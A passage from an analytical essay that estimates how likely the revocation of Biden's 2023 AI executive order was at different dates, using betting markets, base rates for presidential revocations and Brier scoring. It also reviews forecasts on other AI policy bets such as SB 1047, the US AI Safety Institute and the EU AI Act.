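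Bronfman considers three objections. Good evidence sometimes misleads, so a surprise might be nobody's fault. What the evidence supported also seems to depend only on the evidence, not on what happened later. Finally, it seems unfair to criticise people using something they could not have known. The first objection limits how much a result can show, but does not make it worthless. The unfairness is also less serious than it looks, because the critic is using the result to check whether she or the decision-makers read the evidence correctly, not to blame anyone for failing to foresee it.

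For the 2023 order, the size of the correction matters, and it depends on how unsure the critic was to begin with. Suppose a critic thinks the evidence of October 2023 is equally likely to have supported a 30% or a 60% chance of revocation, for an average of 45%. (These numbers are also invented.) Revocation was twice as likely on the 60% reading, so she should now give that reading twice the weight of the other, which raises her average to 50%. If she had been certain that the evidence supported 30%, her estimate should not change. *only fools avoid hindsight bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people who are unsure what probability they gave an event earlier have reason to revise their guess at that probability once they know what happened.

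Some of what psychologists call hindsight bias may therefore be reasonable. Hedden calls his defence partial because people can still shift too far, or shift to protect their self-esteem. A shift of five points is much smaller than the one needed to conclude that everyone should have foreseen the revocation.

### Scoring forecasts

One revocation cannot prove the common complaint that the advocates put its chance too low, just as Clinton's defeat did not prove Nate Silver's forecast wrong. It would plainly disprove only a forecast of 0%. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is a property of a set of forecasts. Someone who gave revocation a 30% chance expected about three in ten such events to happen, and this may have been one of the three.

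Even a correct forecasting method will miss at a predictable rate. *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise* calculates this rate for annual forecasts of atmospheric carbon dioxide, each of which gives a range of likely values. If the method is correct, the true figure will fall outside the range in slightly more than 4% of years. The chance of at least one miss is about 21% over five years, 37% over ten, and 50% over fifteen.

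A single event can still favour one forecaster over another. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that, on the morning of the election, Silver's website FiveThirtyEight gave Clinton a 72% chance of winning, *The New York Times* 91%, *The Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. All four forecasts allowed for a Trump victory, but FiveThirtyEight gave it a chance of about 28%, roughly 28 times Princeton's 1%. Someone who had trusted the two equally before the election had good reason to prefer FiveThirtyEight afterwards.

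Testing calibration requires many forecasts of separate events. Say a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance and only five happen. If she were calibrated, five or fewer would happen about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence against her. If she makes 100 such forecasts and only 50 of the events happen, luck is no longer a believable explanation, because the chance of so few is below one in ten thousand. Presidential elections happen only every four years, so a record that long is far off (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*).

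The usual way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, you write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The forecaster's score is the average of these squares over all her forecasts, and lower is better. The funder in the earlier example gave revocation a 40% chance. Trump revoked the order, so her score for that forecast is (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If he had left the order alone, her score would have been (0.4 − 0)², or 0.16.

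Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so on this one question the funder did worse than a person who knew nothing. But if she gives 40% to ten events and four of them happen, she averages 0.24, which is slightly better. She also gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the chance is 40%, her expected score is 0.24 if she says so, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.40 if she says 0%.

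Forecasters can lengthen their record by predicting many results at once. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) averages Brier scores over all the states its models cover. But state results in one election are not fully independent, because a polling error in one state often appears in neighbouring states too. Fifty state forecasts from one year therefore provide less evidence of a forecaster's skill than fifty forecasts about unrelated questions.

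Results can't show whether a forecast was good if the forecast is too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be operating between 1971 and 1991. The prediction could fit different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Similarly, MIRI's statement that policy was "very unlikely to save us" could mean a 2% chance or a 15% chance, and it can't be scored without knowing which was meant.

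### What people knew, could have learned, and could not have known

A bad result gives a critic a reason to look for a mistake in the decision. Whether there was one depends on what kind of ignorance, if any, led to the decision.

Anyone working on the 2023 order knew that a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order by signing another, and that there would be an election in November 2024. An advocate who planned as if the order would be permanent reasoned badly from facts she already had, and she would deserve criticism for that even if the order had survived.

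Anyone who looked could have found other facts, such as how often new presidents had cancelled similar orders or what the polls showed. Not knowing these facts is a fault if finding out would have taken little effort compared with what was at stake. A funder about to commit $3 million can reasonably spend a few days on the question, but it would be odd to expect the same of a graduate choosing between two fellowships. Baron and Hershey note that an argument for gathering more information is equally good or bad whatever happens later, although a failure makes people notice it more. A critic should therefore be able to say what the advocates ought to have looked up, how much effort it would have taken, and how it might have changed their plans.

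Even diligent people could not have known some things. In October 2023 they could estimate Trump's chance of winning, but they could not know that he would win. Wittlin discusses a weather forecaster who predicts rain with 80% confidence and is wrong. If the weather behaved in a way that no meteorologist of the time could have understood, a good forecaster would have been no more likely than a bad one to get it right, so the dry day is no evidence about the forecaster.

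Only the first two kinds of fact can support blame. A fact can also move from one kind to another over time. Trump could only promise to cancel the order once Biden had signed it, so nobody drafting it could have taken that promise into account. But people who committed more staff to defending the order after the promise could have read about the promise in a newspaper.

### The same rule for wins

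Anyone who excuses a loss as bad luck must discount a later win as good luck. This is partly a matter of fairness, but it also follows from Bayes' rule. In the example of the strategist, sound strategists win 50% of their bets and poor ones win 30%, so one win raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 62.5%. Before the result, the judge puts the chance of a loss at 60% and of a win at 40%. Weighted by those chances, the rise in the probability of soundness after a win and the fall after a loss cancel exactly. A judge who gives credit for wins and forgives losses will, on average, think better of every strategist over time, including the poor ones.

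Under the rule, a win and a loss can count differently, as long as the judge uses the same assumptions for both. Here a win moves her estimate by 12.5 points and a loss by about 8, because wins are rarer. On these figures, if a strategist wins two independent bets and loses three, the judge's estimate ends up almost exactly where it started, at 50%.

An advocate who calls the revocation bad luck because it depended on an election cannot cite a later revival of federal oversight as proof of her foresight if that revival depended on something equally unpredictable. A critic who counts the revocation against the advocates must also count a revival in their favour, to the extent that their work helped bring it about.

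People investigate losses far more than wins. As Baron and Hershey observe, governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. An inquiry into a failure will probably find a warning that somebody ignored, but an inquiry into a success might have found one too. A critic should ask how many successful projects had similar warnings before treating an ignored warning as damning.

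### Whether luck can change blame

So far, results have mattered only as evidence about the decision. Some philosophers think that a result can change how much blame a person deserves even when everybody knows exactly how the person decided. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of 1976 papers. In one of Nagel's examples, a driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. An equally careless driver who meets no child has much less to blame himself for.

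The best argument for letting the result count is that people are responsible for what they do, and killing a child is a different act from risking a child's life, as the law generally recognizes. Anyone who refuses to count luck in results must also explain why other luck should count, since people do not choose their temperament, their upbringing or the situations that test them. Nagel feared that if we subtract everything outside a person's control, almost nothing is left to blame. Williams, who was more interested in how people see their own choices, imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family for his art. He argued that whether the painter can justify this to himself depends on whether he succeeds.

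The case against blaming the unlucky driver more is that both drivers made the same choice and had the same control over what followed, so it is hard to name anything he did worse. He owes something to the child's family, and people are grieving, which can explain the harsher reaction to him. Baron and Hershey add practical reasons for punishing people more when the harm is greater. Courts seldom know what someone knew, so serious harm is a clue to serious negligence, and a simple rule may set a clearer example. These reasons could justify the heavier punishment without making the unlucky driver more blameworthy. According to *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, hindsight bias probably distorts criminal justice considerably, so some of the extra blame may also be a mistake.

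The argument against Williams seems stronger for judging how well somebody chose, as a charge of strategic error does, but his view has more force on what people owe afterwards. An advocate who persuades a graduate to take a government job may have given good advice, but if a new administration abolishes the job, the advocate has more reason than a bystander to help the graduate find another.

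## The probability that the executive order would be revoked

A critic who says the advocates should have expected to lose the 2023 order is making a claim about its foresight probability of revocation, meaning the probability supported by the evidence available on a stated date. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate when President Biden signed the order. But anyone could have made one, because the order's survival depended mostly on who won the next election and what the winner would do with it.

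Let r be the chance that a Republican would become president in January 2025, a the chance that a Republican president would revoke the order, and b the chance that a Democratic president would. The probability of revocation is then:

P = r × a + (1 − r) × b

"Revoke" here means to formally cancel the whole order within a year of taking office. If, for example, each party had an even chance of winning the election, and a Republican president were sure to revoke the order and a Democratic president sure to keep it, the probability of revocation (P) would be 50%.

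### The chance of a Republican president

Betting markets gave a running estimate of r. On PredictIt, an American site, a share in a candidate pays $1 if that candidate wins and nothing otherwise, so a price of 43 cents implies a chance of about 43%. Bookmakers and betting exchanges quote odds that convert to percentages in a similar way. In October 2023, neither party had chosen its nominee and people were betting on individuals, so the chance of a Republican president was the sum of the chances of all the Republicans.

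MoneyWeek's *Betting on US politics* lists prices from the British exchange Betfair just over a year before the election. They implied a 35.5% chance for Trump, 32.8% for Biden, and between 2.1% and 6.7% for each of six other people. Trump, Nikki Haley and Ron DeSantis had 43.5 of the 93.7 percentage points listed, which gives the Republicans a 46% chance. Benzinga's *2024 Presidential Election Betting Odds* gives Bet365's odds for 3 October. The implied chances add up to about 113% because the bookmaker builds in a profit margin, and dividing by that total gives the Republicans a 47% chance.

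The Republicans' chance of winning changed much less than the individual candidates' chances. Between late August and mid-November, Trump overtook Biden as Bet365's favourite, but the Republican candidates' combined chance rose only from 45% to 48%. Trump's gain came partly from another Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, and Biden lost ground partly to another Democrat, Gavin Newsom.

These prices are only rough guides. Betfair's bettors gave Michelle Obama a 4.3% chance, though she had never said she was interested in running, and leaving her out raises the Republican share from 46% to 49%. But MoneyWeek's columnist thought bettors underrated Biden, partly because Trump might lose many supporters if he were convicted. On PredictIt, Biden led Trump by 43 cents to 37 in early November, according to a *Financial Times* article quoted by Econlib.

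Polls in late 2023 could not reliably predict who would win the 2024 election. In *Where does the 2024 election stand one year out*, Morris (2023) averaged national polls for the site 538 a week after Biden signed the order, and found Trump on 42.9% and Biden on 42.4%. He warned that between 1952 and 2008, polls taken 300 days before a presidential election had no predictive value. He also simulated the election under six sets of assumptions, and the underdog had at least a one-in-five chance of winning in each. A reasonable value for r on 30 October 2023 is 0.47, and anything from 0.42 to 0.52 would be easy to defend.

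### How often new presidents cancel old orders

It was much harder to say what a Republican president would do. Most executive orders survive, although people often assume that new presidents routinely cancel their predecessors' orders. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) studied all the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013 to see how an order's own features and the later political climate affect how long it lasts. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) repeated and extended that analysis, covering nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021, and found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders.

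That figure includes revocations that came decades later, when a president was clearing out obsolete orders. Lowande and Poznansky therefore focused on the presidential term after the one in which an order was signed, when the chance of revocation was 11%. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. It was also about 3 points higher for orders signed while the president's party controlled Congress, which was not the case in October 2023 because Republicans held the House of Representatives.

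Presidents are also about 6.6 points less likely to revoke orders whose results are hard to undo, such as those that sell land or release secret documents. The 2023 order's instructions to agencies were much easier to undo. Together, these figures suggest a base rate of about 15%, or perhaps slightly more, for an order of this kind under a president of the other party.

Counts from presidents' first years are lower still. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the same subject, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's. Each predecessor had signed more than 250 orders over eight years, so each new president revoked less than 10% of them in that first year.

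A Democratic president might also have revoked the order. Lowande and Poznansky found that most revoked orders were revoked by a president of the signer's party, and 29% by the signer. Biden might have replaced his own order with an updated one, although the advocates would hardly have seen that as a defeat. Setting b to 0.05 allows for revocation by a Democrat. With a at the base rate of 0.15, P is about 10%.

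But 15% is probably too low for a, because the average order is obscure and this one was the federal government's main policy on AI. The estimate depends heavily on which earlier orders one compares it with. One possible comparison is the Mexico City policy, which bars American aid money from going to foreign organisations that provide abortions. Ronald Reagan introduced it, and every change of party in the White House since has led to a reversal. If AI had already been that kind of issue in 2023, a would have been close to 1.

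The record of earlier AI orders was evidence against revocation. Such orders had passed from a president of one party to a president of the other only once before, and they had survived. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) reports that Biden's White House kept the AI orders Trump signed in his first term. Axios (2024) notes that Congress had written one of them into law as part of the National AI Initiative Act.

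The 2023 order belonged somewhere between these two cases. Lowande and Poznansky note that presidents also revoke orders to signal to their supporters, and a prominent order makes a better signal than an obscure one. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, to make companies report on their models. Route Fifty counts this use of the Act among the order's controversial aspects. However, Axios observed that the order largely did not try to regulate private companies, which gave them less reason to lobby for its repeal. A fair value for a is 0.5, within a range of about 0.3 to 0.75. This is a judgement, since no dataset contains enough similar orders to measure it.

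With these inputs, the probability of revocation on the day Biden signed the order was 0.47 × 0.5 + 0.53 × 0.05, or about 26%. Most of the uncertainty came from a. Varying a across its range changes P by 21 points, while varying r across its range changes P by less than five points and moving b from 0.02 to 0.10 changes it by about four. Asking Republican staff what they thought of the order would therefore have improved the estimate that autumn more than reading another poll.

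### Trump's promise

On 2 December 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order". He said he would do it on his first day, and promised in the same sentence to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he had also accused Biden's homeland security secretary of using AI to censor political speech. Trump had tied the order to free speech, an issue that his supporters already cared about and that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

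Presidents do not always end policies they attack. Lowande and Poznansky mention that George W. Bush and Trump both publicly opposed the work of a federal environmental justice office from Clinton's presidency, but the order that created it remained in effect. Trump also tried and failed to end Obama's programme for people whose parents had brought them to the country illegally as children. Cancelling the AI order would be much easier, since it needed only a signature, and Trump had specifically promised to do it. A probability of 0.9 for Trump seems about right.

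The promise did not commit any other Republican. On 22 December, MoneyWeek's *Betting on politics* (2023) reported that Betfair gave Trump a 42% chance of winning the presidency and an 85.4% chance of winning the nomination. Dividing the first by the second gives him a 49% chance of winning the presidency if nominated. If another Republican nominee would have had roughly the same chance, r was 0.49, and Trump accounted for about 85% of it. Using 0.9 for Trump and keeping 0.5 for any other Republican gives an average of 0.84 for a. P is then 0.49 × 0.84 + 0.51 × 0.05, or about 44%.

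So the probability rose by 18 points in under two months, although the Republicans' chance of winning rose by only two. Someone who followed the election closely but didn't know about the Cedar Rapids speech would have missed nearly all of this change.

Some specialists may have missed the leading Republican candidate's promise to reverse the order. On 25 January 2024, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) warned in *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* that the order's guidelines could be "toothless and transitory" unless Congress acted, because the next administration could reverse them. They did not mention the candidate's promise, although he had already made it. One article can't show what the advocates knew, but it shows that people were publicly discussing the general risk well before the election.

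Forecasters still saw the election as a toss-up that month. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) reported even odds on PredictIt and the forecasting site Metaculus, while Manifold, which uses play money, leaned towards Biden and Polymarket, which uses cryptocurrency, leaned towards Trump. Nate Silver also gave Biden and Trump about even odds in a rematch. The commentator Matthew Yglesias gave Trump a 60% chance, which would raise P to about 52%.

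### From June 2024 to the inauguration

By late June, barring an upset, Trump would be the nominee, and Polymarket gave him a 59% chance of winning. Setting r to 0.59 and a to 0.9 gives a P of 55%. Roberts (2024), in *Crypto markets give Trump a 59% chance of winning*, was unsure whether to believe the market. Polls showed Trump only slightly ahead, and almost all of his leads were within the margin of error. The bettors might have noticed something that pollsters had missed, or they might have been cryptocurrency enthusiasts who favoured Trump. Someone who distrusted the market and set r to 0.5 would have got a P of about 48%.

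On 8 July the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Fortune (2024) traced this back to Trump's campaign pledge. The platform made his promise party policy, so other Republicans were more likely to carry it out too. Raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.95 increases *P* from 55% to 58%. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the platform's position an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's decision to act alone. By then, Trump had been promising for seven months to cancel the order, so Thierer's lack of surprise is weak evidence that people could have predicted the backlash in October 2023.

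When Kamala Harris was about to replace Biden as the Democratic candidate, Brookings expected her to keep the order as a guiding document, which supports a low value for b. The order's future now depended almost entirely on the election. Fortune (2024) reported two days before the vote that Trump's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi had fallen from 64.6% on Tuesday to 51% on Sunday. PredictIt had Harris slightly ahead. Based on Kalshi's prices, the probability of revocation fell from 63% to 51% in five days, without any news about AI policy.

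Trump's victory removed this uncertainty by making r effectively 1, so P was equal to a. A few people still thought the order might partly survive. Axios suggested in December that Trump might overhaul its reporting requirements and its standards for government purchasing. In the week before the inauguration, the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* named Trump's alliance with Elon Musk as a source of uncertainty. Setting a at 0.95 allows for these doubts.

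Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order* collects more than a dozen dated statements about whether the order would be revoked. Only two date from before the election, Trump's promise and the party platform, and both were statements of intent. All the dated forecasts by lawyers, journalists and policy analysts came after the election, when the biggest uncertainty, who would be president, had been resolved. People who remember that everyone expected the revocation may be thinking of the weeks after the election.

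### What the Metaculus and Kalshi forecasts measured

A public forecast of almost exactly this event was available before the election. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) opened on 19 January 2024 and attracted 31 forecasters. Their combined forecast stood at about 89% when the question resolved as "yes" on 20 January 2025. By then Trump had won the election and was taking office, so that figure is not evidence of what people expected when the question opened. The forecasts that matter for judging the advocates are those from the question's first days. Metaculus chose 22 January 2024 for its spot score, which rates the forecast at a single point in time.

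Even those early forecasts would need adjusting, because the question asked whether anyone would revoke *or materially amend* the order before November 2028. Many more events would therefore count as a "yes", including amendments by a president who supported the order. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents had revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%. A Democratic president would have had almost five years from January 2024 to amend an order about a fast-changing technology.

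Suppose a forecaster that month gave each party an even chance of winning. Suppose she also thought there was a 90% chance that a Republican president would revoke or materially amend the order by November 2028, and a 30% chance, chosen only for illustration, that a Democratic one would. She should then have answered the Metaculus question with 60%, but she could reasonably have put the chance of outright revocation by January 2026 at about 44%.

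The closing combined forecast still gave an 11% chance that the order would survive without any material change, even though the winner of the election was known and the question's wording was generous. Some of the 31 forecasters may not have updated their answers after the election, but the forecast is still a reason to be cautious about any estimate of a above 0.95, even in January 2025.

On 9 November 2024, four days after the election, Kalshi opened *Will Trump take down or change Biden's AI order* (2024), a market on whether Trump would repeal or modify the order before 1 May 2025. Its prices could therefore show only what traders expected Trump to do once in office. A critic who uses them to judge a 2023 decision is assuming that Trump would win.

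### Objections to the base rates

Someone who knows the outcome can choose whichever base rate suits their argument. A critic will cite the Mexico City policy and a defender the 11%. One safeguard is to start with figures from researchers who did not have this order in mind. Thrower published her study in 2017. Lowande and Poznansky submitted theirs in June 2023, more than four months before Biden signed the order, but it did not appear until January 2024. An advocate in October 2023 could not have known their 11% figure, but could have read Thrower's paper or counted the revocations in public records.

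This safeguard covers only the starting point of 15%. Anyone who raises it to 50% today because the order was prominent and controversial already knows that Trump revoked it, so hindsight bias may inflate their estimate. A rough correction is to subtract the 11 points found in Fischhoff's first experiments. This lowers a from 0.50 to 0.39 and P for October 2023 from 26% to 21%. The correction is worth making, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in a.

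A defender of the advocates might also argue that orders on technical subjects usually survive a change of party, which was a good argument in October 2023. Biden had left Trump's AI orders alone, and a Republican president might well have kept the parts of Biden's order on cybersecurity or hiring and quietly dropped the rest. This is the main reason for setting *a* at 0.5 instead of 0.8. The argument became much weaker in December, because it relied on what had happened to other orders and Trump's promise was direct evidence about this one. It was still somewhat useful for predicting what would happen to other policies. In the week Trump took office, Michigan Public's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (2025) reported that he wanted to keep one Biden measure on AI.

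### A defensible range for each date

The ranges below come from varying all the inputs within reasonable limits. They are wide at first, mainly because nobody knew how a Republican president would treat the order.

| Date | r | a | b | P | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 26% | 15–40% |
| 22 December 2023 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 44% | 35–50% |
| 24 June 2024 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 55% | 45–60% |
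| 3 November 2024 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 51% | 45–60% |
| Mid-November 2024 | 1.00 | 0.95 | n/a | 95% | 85–98% |

The first row shows that a sensible person need not have expected revocation when Biden signed the order. Even if every possible Republican president had been certain to revoke it, P would have been only about 50%, because the Republicans had slightly less than an even chance of winning. A critic who argues for a higher figure for October 2023 would have to explain why the betting markets were wrong about the election. The 40% in the imaginary funder's memo was already near the pessimistic end of the range, especially as it counted only revocation by the end of January 2025.

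The same row also shows that complacency was unjustified, because an advocate could have put the probability below 10% only by assuming that the government's main AI policy was no more tempting to revoke than an average order. Ignoring the range in October 2023 would have meant approving a four-year project that depended on companies' reports to the government without asking what the project would be worth if the reports stopped in early 2025.

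An organisation that ignored the range at the end of December would have been relying on an October estimate and treating Trump's promise as campaign talk. By June 2024, the order was about as likely to be revoked as to survive, so an organisation whose work depended on it needed a plan for each outcome. After the election, the odds were roughly 19 to 1 in favour of revocation, and an organisation that hired someone on a two-year contract to help companies comply with the reporting rule would have been betting that the order would survive.

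## The odds on the other policy bets, and how far they were linked

The advocates made other policy bets besides the 2023 order, and forecasters estimated the odds for most of them. These estimates are rougher than the election odds. Many come from Manifold, where people bet play money and even a busy question has only a few dozen traders, and some were made after the result was largely known.

### Reporting rules and a federal law

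The earliest useful forecasts come from a two-day workshop run by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Aldred (2023) published the results that May in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*. The participants were about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists, with an average of five or six answering each question. Their median forecasts gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026, and a 15% chance of limits on computing capacity by 2027. They also thought American policy was unlikely to do much to reduce the risk of human extinction before then.

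Biden's order required such reports less than six months later. The 15% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. One miss is weak evidence, but this forecast was too pessimistic about government.

Whether the requirement would last was a separate question. Manifold's *Trump elected president -> AI model reporting requirements in place* asked whether, if Trump won, companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model would still be required on 31 December 2025 to report their plans, security and red-teaming results (from deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) to the federal government. Eighteen traders gave this a 12% chance, but the price is undated, so they may have been predicting the revocation or may already have read about it. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025)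 stands at 15% with 106 forecasters, but it opened in November 2025, more than nine months after the revocation, so it can't show what people expected beforehand.

Forecasters were too optimistic about Congress. In autumn 2024, Metaculus users gave an 83% chance that the U.S. would pass legislation requiring cybersecurity around AI models by 2030 (Aldred and Lawrence, *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*). A companion question with a deadline of 2026 stood at 54%. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* later covered any federal statute with binding requirements aimed specifically at AI, and the answer for the period before 2026 was no. A cybersecurity mandate would very probably have counted, so the 54% was too high. By the second half of 2025, the 126 forecasters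 on a broader question listed by Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) gave a federal AI bill only a 5% chance before the end of the year.

### SB 1047

While California's bill was on Governor Newsom's desk in September 2024, a market put the chance of a veto near 50%. *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* asked why the estimate was so high when the base rate for vetoes was about 15%. Commenters replied that the bill was unusual. They said Newsom had national ambitions and would not want to annoy Silicon Valley or Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who had publicly opposed the bill. Seven Democratic legislators had also voted against it. One commenter put the chance of a veto at 80% and another at 60%.

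The second of these traders admitted that much of their bet against the bill was an "emotional hedge", which would pay out if the result they feared happened. If enough supporters of a bill do this, the market price will overstate the chance of a veto.

In another snapshot from that month, 35 traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to the bill becoming law unsigned. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Anyone who committed staff to the bill that month could have seen from these odds that it would probably fail, but the people who began drafting it much earlier didn't have them.

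### The American institute

In early 2025 several observers expected the American safety institute to close. Its director announced her departure in February, and the head of its parent agency had already left (Fortune, 2025). A forum post, *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*, reported 497 planned job cuts, some of them in semiconductor programmes. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* describes a memo about dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. Nearly all of the institute's staff were probationary, so the memo would have been an "existential threat" to it, but the administration revised it and the threat passed.

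A trader on Manifold's *Will the US AISI cease to exist under trump?* wrote that the institute would probably shut soon because Trump had revoked the order that the trader believed had established it. Someone who posted the same argument on another forum later sold their shares after deciding that the institute depended less on the order than they had thought. They then expected, without much confidence, that Trump would reorganise and rebrand it. The administration did so in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

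The question of whether the institute would "cease to exist" resolved as yes. Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, on whether anyone would announce a shutdown in 2025, resolved as no because a moderator judged CAISI to be a restructured version of the same organisation. The observers who expected the work to stop were wrong. CAISI's stated tasks still included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and by May 2026 it was reviewing companies' models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

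Manifold's *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024) asked whether Congress would give the institute more money for the 2026 fiscal year than for 2025. Nine traders put the probability at 34% before the election. It was 30% about five months after the election and 26% some time after the renaming. The question assumed a Trump victory, so the election result alone gave traders no reason to change their estimates. With so few traders, the eight-point fall may mean nothing.

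### Europe, the summits and a second try in California

*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (Beck, Aldred and Morrison, 2023) is a forecasting question about what are now usually called general-purpose models. It opened in October 2023, shortly before France, Germany and Italy publicly backed self-regulation, and resolved as yes the following July. Its 92 forecasters finished at 99%, but the final figure doesn't show how much they doubted this outcome during the dispute.

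In May 2026 European legislators agreed to postpone a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and border control. IAPP's *The EU AI Act deadline moved. Vendor questionnaires will not* reports that these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of summer 2026. Early in 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that companies might have to wait until at least May to find out whether there would be a delay. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system sold before the new date may stay outside the rules indefinitely unless its maker substantially changes it.

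California tried again after the veto. In early 2025, ten traders on Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* put the chance at 51%. The state had such a law by October, with Newsom still governor. The table has no forecast for the European delay or the change of focus at the Paris summit, so those two can be judged here only by their results.

| Source | Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
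|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldred | Will the US require reporting of large training runs by 2026? | May 2023 | 5–6 on average | 15% | Yes, in October 2023, until January 2025 |
| Manifold | If Trump wins, will model reporting rules be in place on 31 December 2025? | Undated | 18 | 12% | No |
| Aldred and Lawrence | Will a US law require cybersecurity around AI models before 2026? | Autumn 2024 | Not given | 54% | Very probably no |
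| Metaculus | Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026? | Second half of 2025 | 126 | 5% | No |
| Manifold | Which action will Newsom take on SB 1047? | September 2024 | 35 | 77% veto | Veto |
| Manifold | If Trump wins, will the institute's shutdown be announced in 2025? | No dated price | 65 | n/a | No |
| Manifold | Will the institute cease to exist under Trump? | No dated price | 11 | n/a | Yes |
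| Manifold | If Trump wins, will the institute's funding rise for 2026? | Before November 2024 | 9 | 34% | Unresolved at the last price |
| Manifold | Will California pass an AI safety bill in 2025? | Early 2025 | 10 | 51% | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | Will the EU AI Act regulate foundation models? | July 2024, at close | 92 | 99% | Yes |
| None | Will the EU delay its high-risk rules? | n/a | n/a | n/a | Agreed in May 2026 |
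| None | Will later summits keep their focus on safety? | n/a | n/a | n/a | Paris turned to growth |

In May 2023 the forecasters underestimated the White House, and in autumn 2024 they overestimated Congress. There are far too few forecasts to measure anyone's calibration, but they do not suggest that people who followed AI policy were always too hopeful.

### The surprise of 2023

The successes of 2023 surprised many people who worried about AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, and that they should revise their views more than they had. Someone replied that nobody yet knew how much pessimism was right, because governments might still do something harmful.

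Two days after Biden signed the order, Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argued that many stories about AI catastrophe had wrongly assumed that society would hardly react. He pointed to the order, the British summit and the statement on extinction, which all came while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected substantial regulation whatever advocates did, so he urged them to work on targeting it well. He gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible tests for deception by the most powerful models.

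In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin wrote that the world so far was "some people's 98th percentile" for success in AI governance, meaning that they would have given a better outcome only about a one-in-fifty chance. For Martin it was around the 60th percentile. He thought governments had been slow because officials had not understood the danger, and that they would act now that they understood it.

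Others who replied to Barnett were less sure that the progress would last. Harrison Durland wanted to know how often such political talk had led to action. He feared that governments would delay or water down their measures, or aim them at lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. Another critic said that the wins had taken enormous effort by people in AI safety and would not continue without it. Someone tested that claim against China, which had regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022 although worries about extinction had less influence there. They concluded that governments wanted to regulate AI anyway, but that worries about extinction had clearly shaped key parts of Biden's order.

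Durland's warning looks better today than one reader's comment, in agreement with Barnett, that "the genie can't be put back in the bottle". Another reader was surprised by how little AI had become a partisan issue, a month before Trump made his promise in Cedar Rapids.

### Why some decline was likely after 2023

If luck helped make a year unusually good, the next year will probably be less good, because the same luck is unlikely to recur. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If yearly results follow a bell curve and this year's result is *z* standard deviations above average, the best forecast for next year is ρ × *z* standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation between one year's result and the next.

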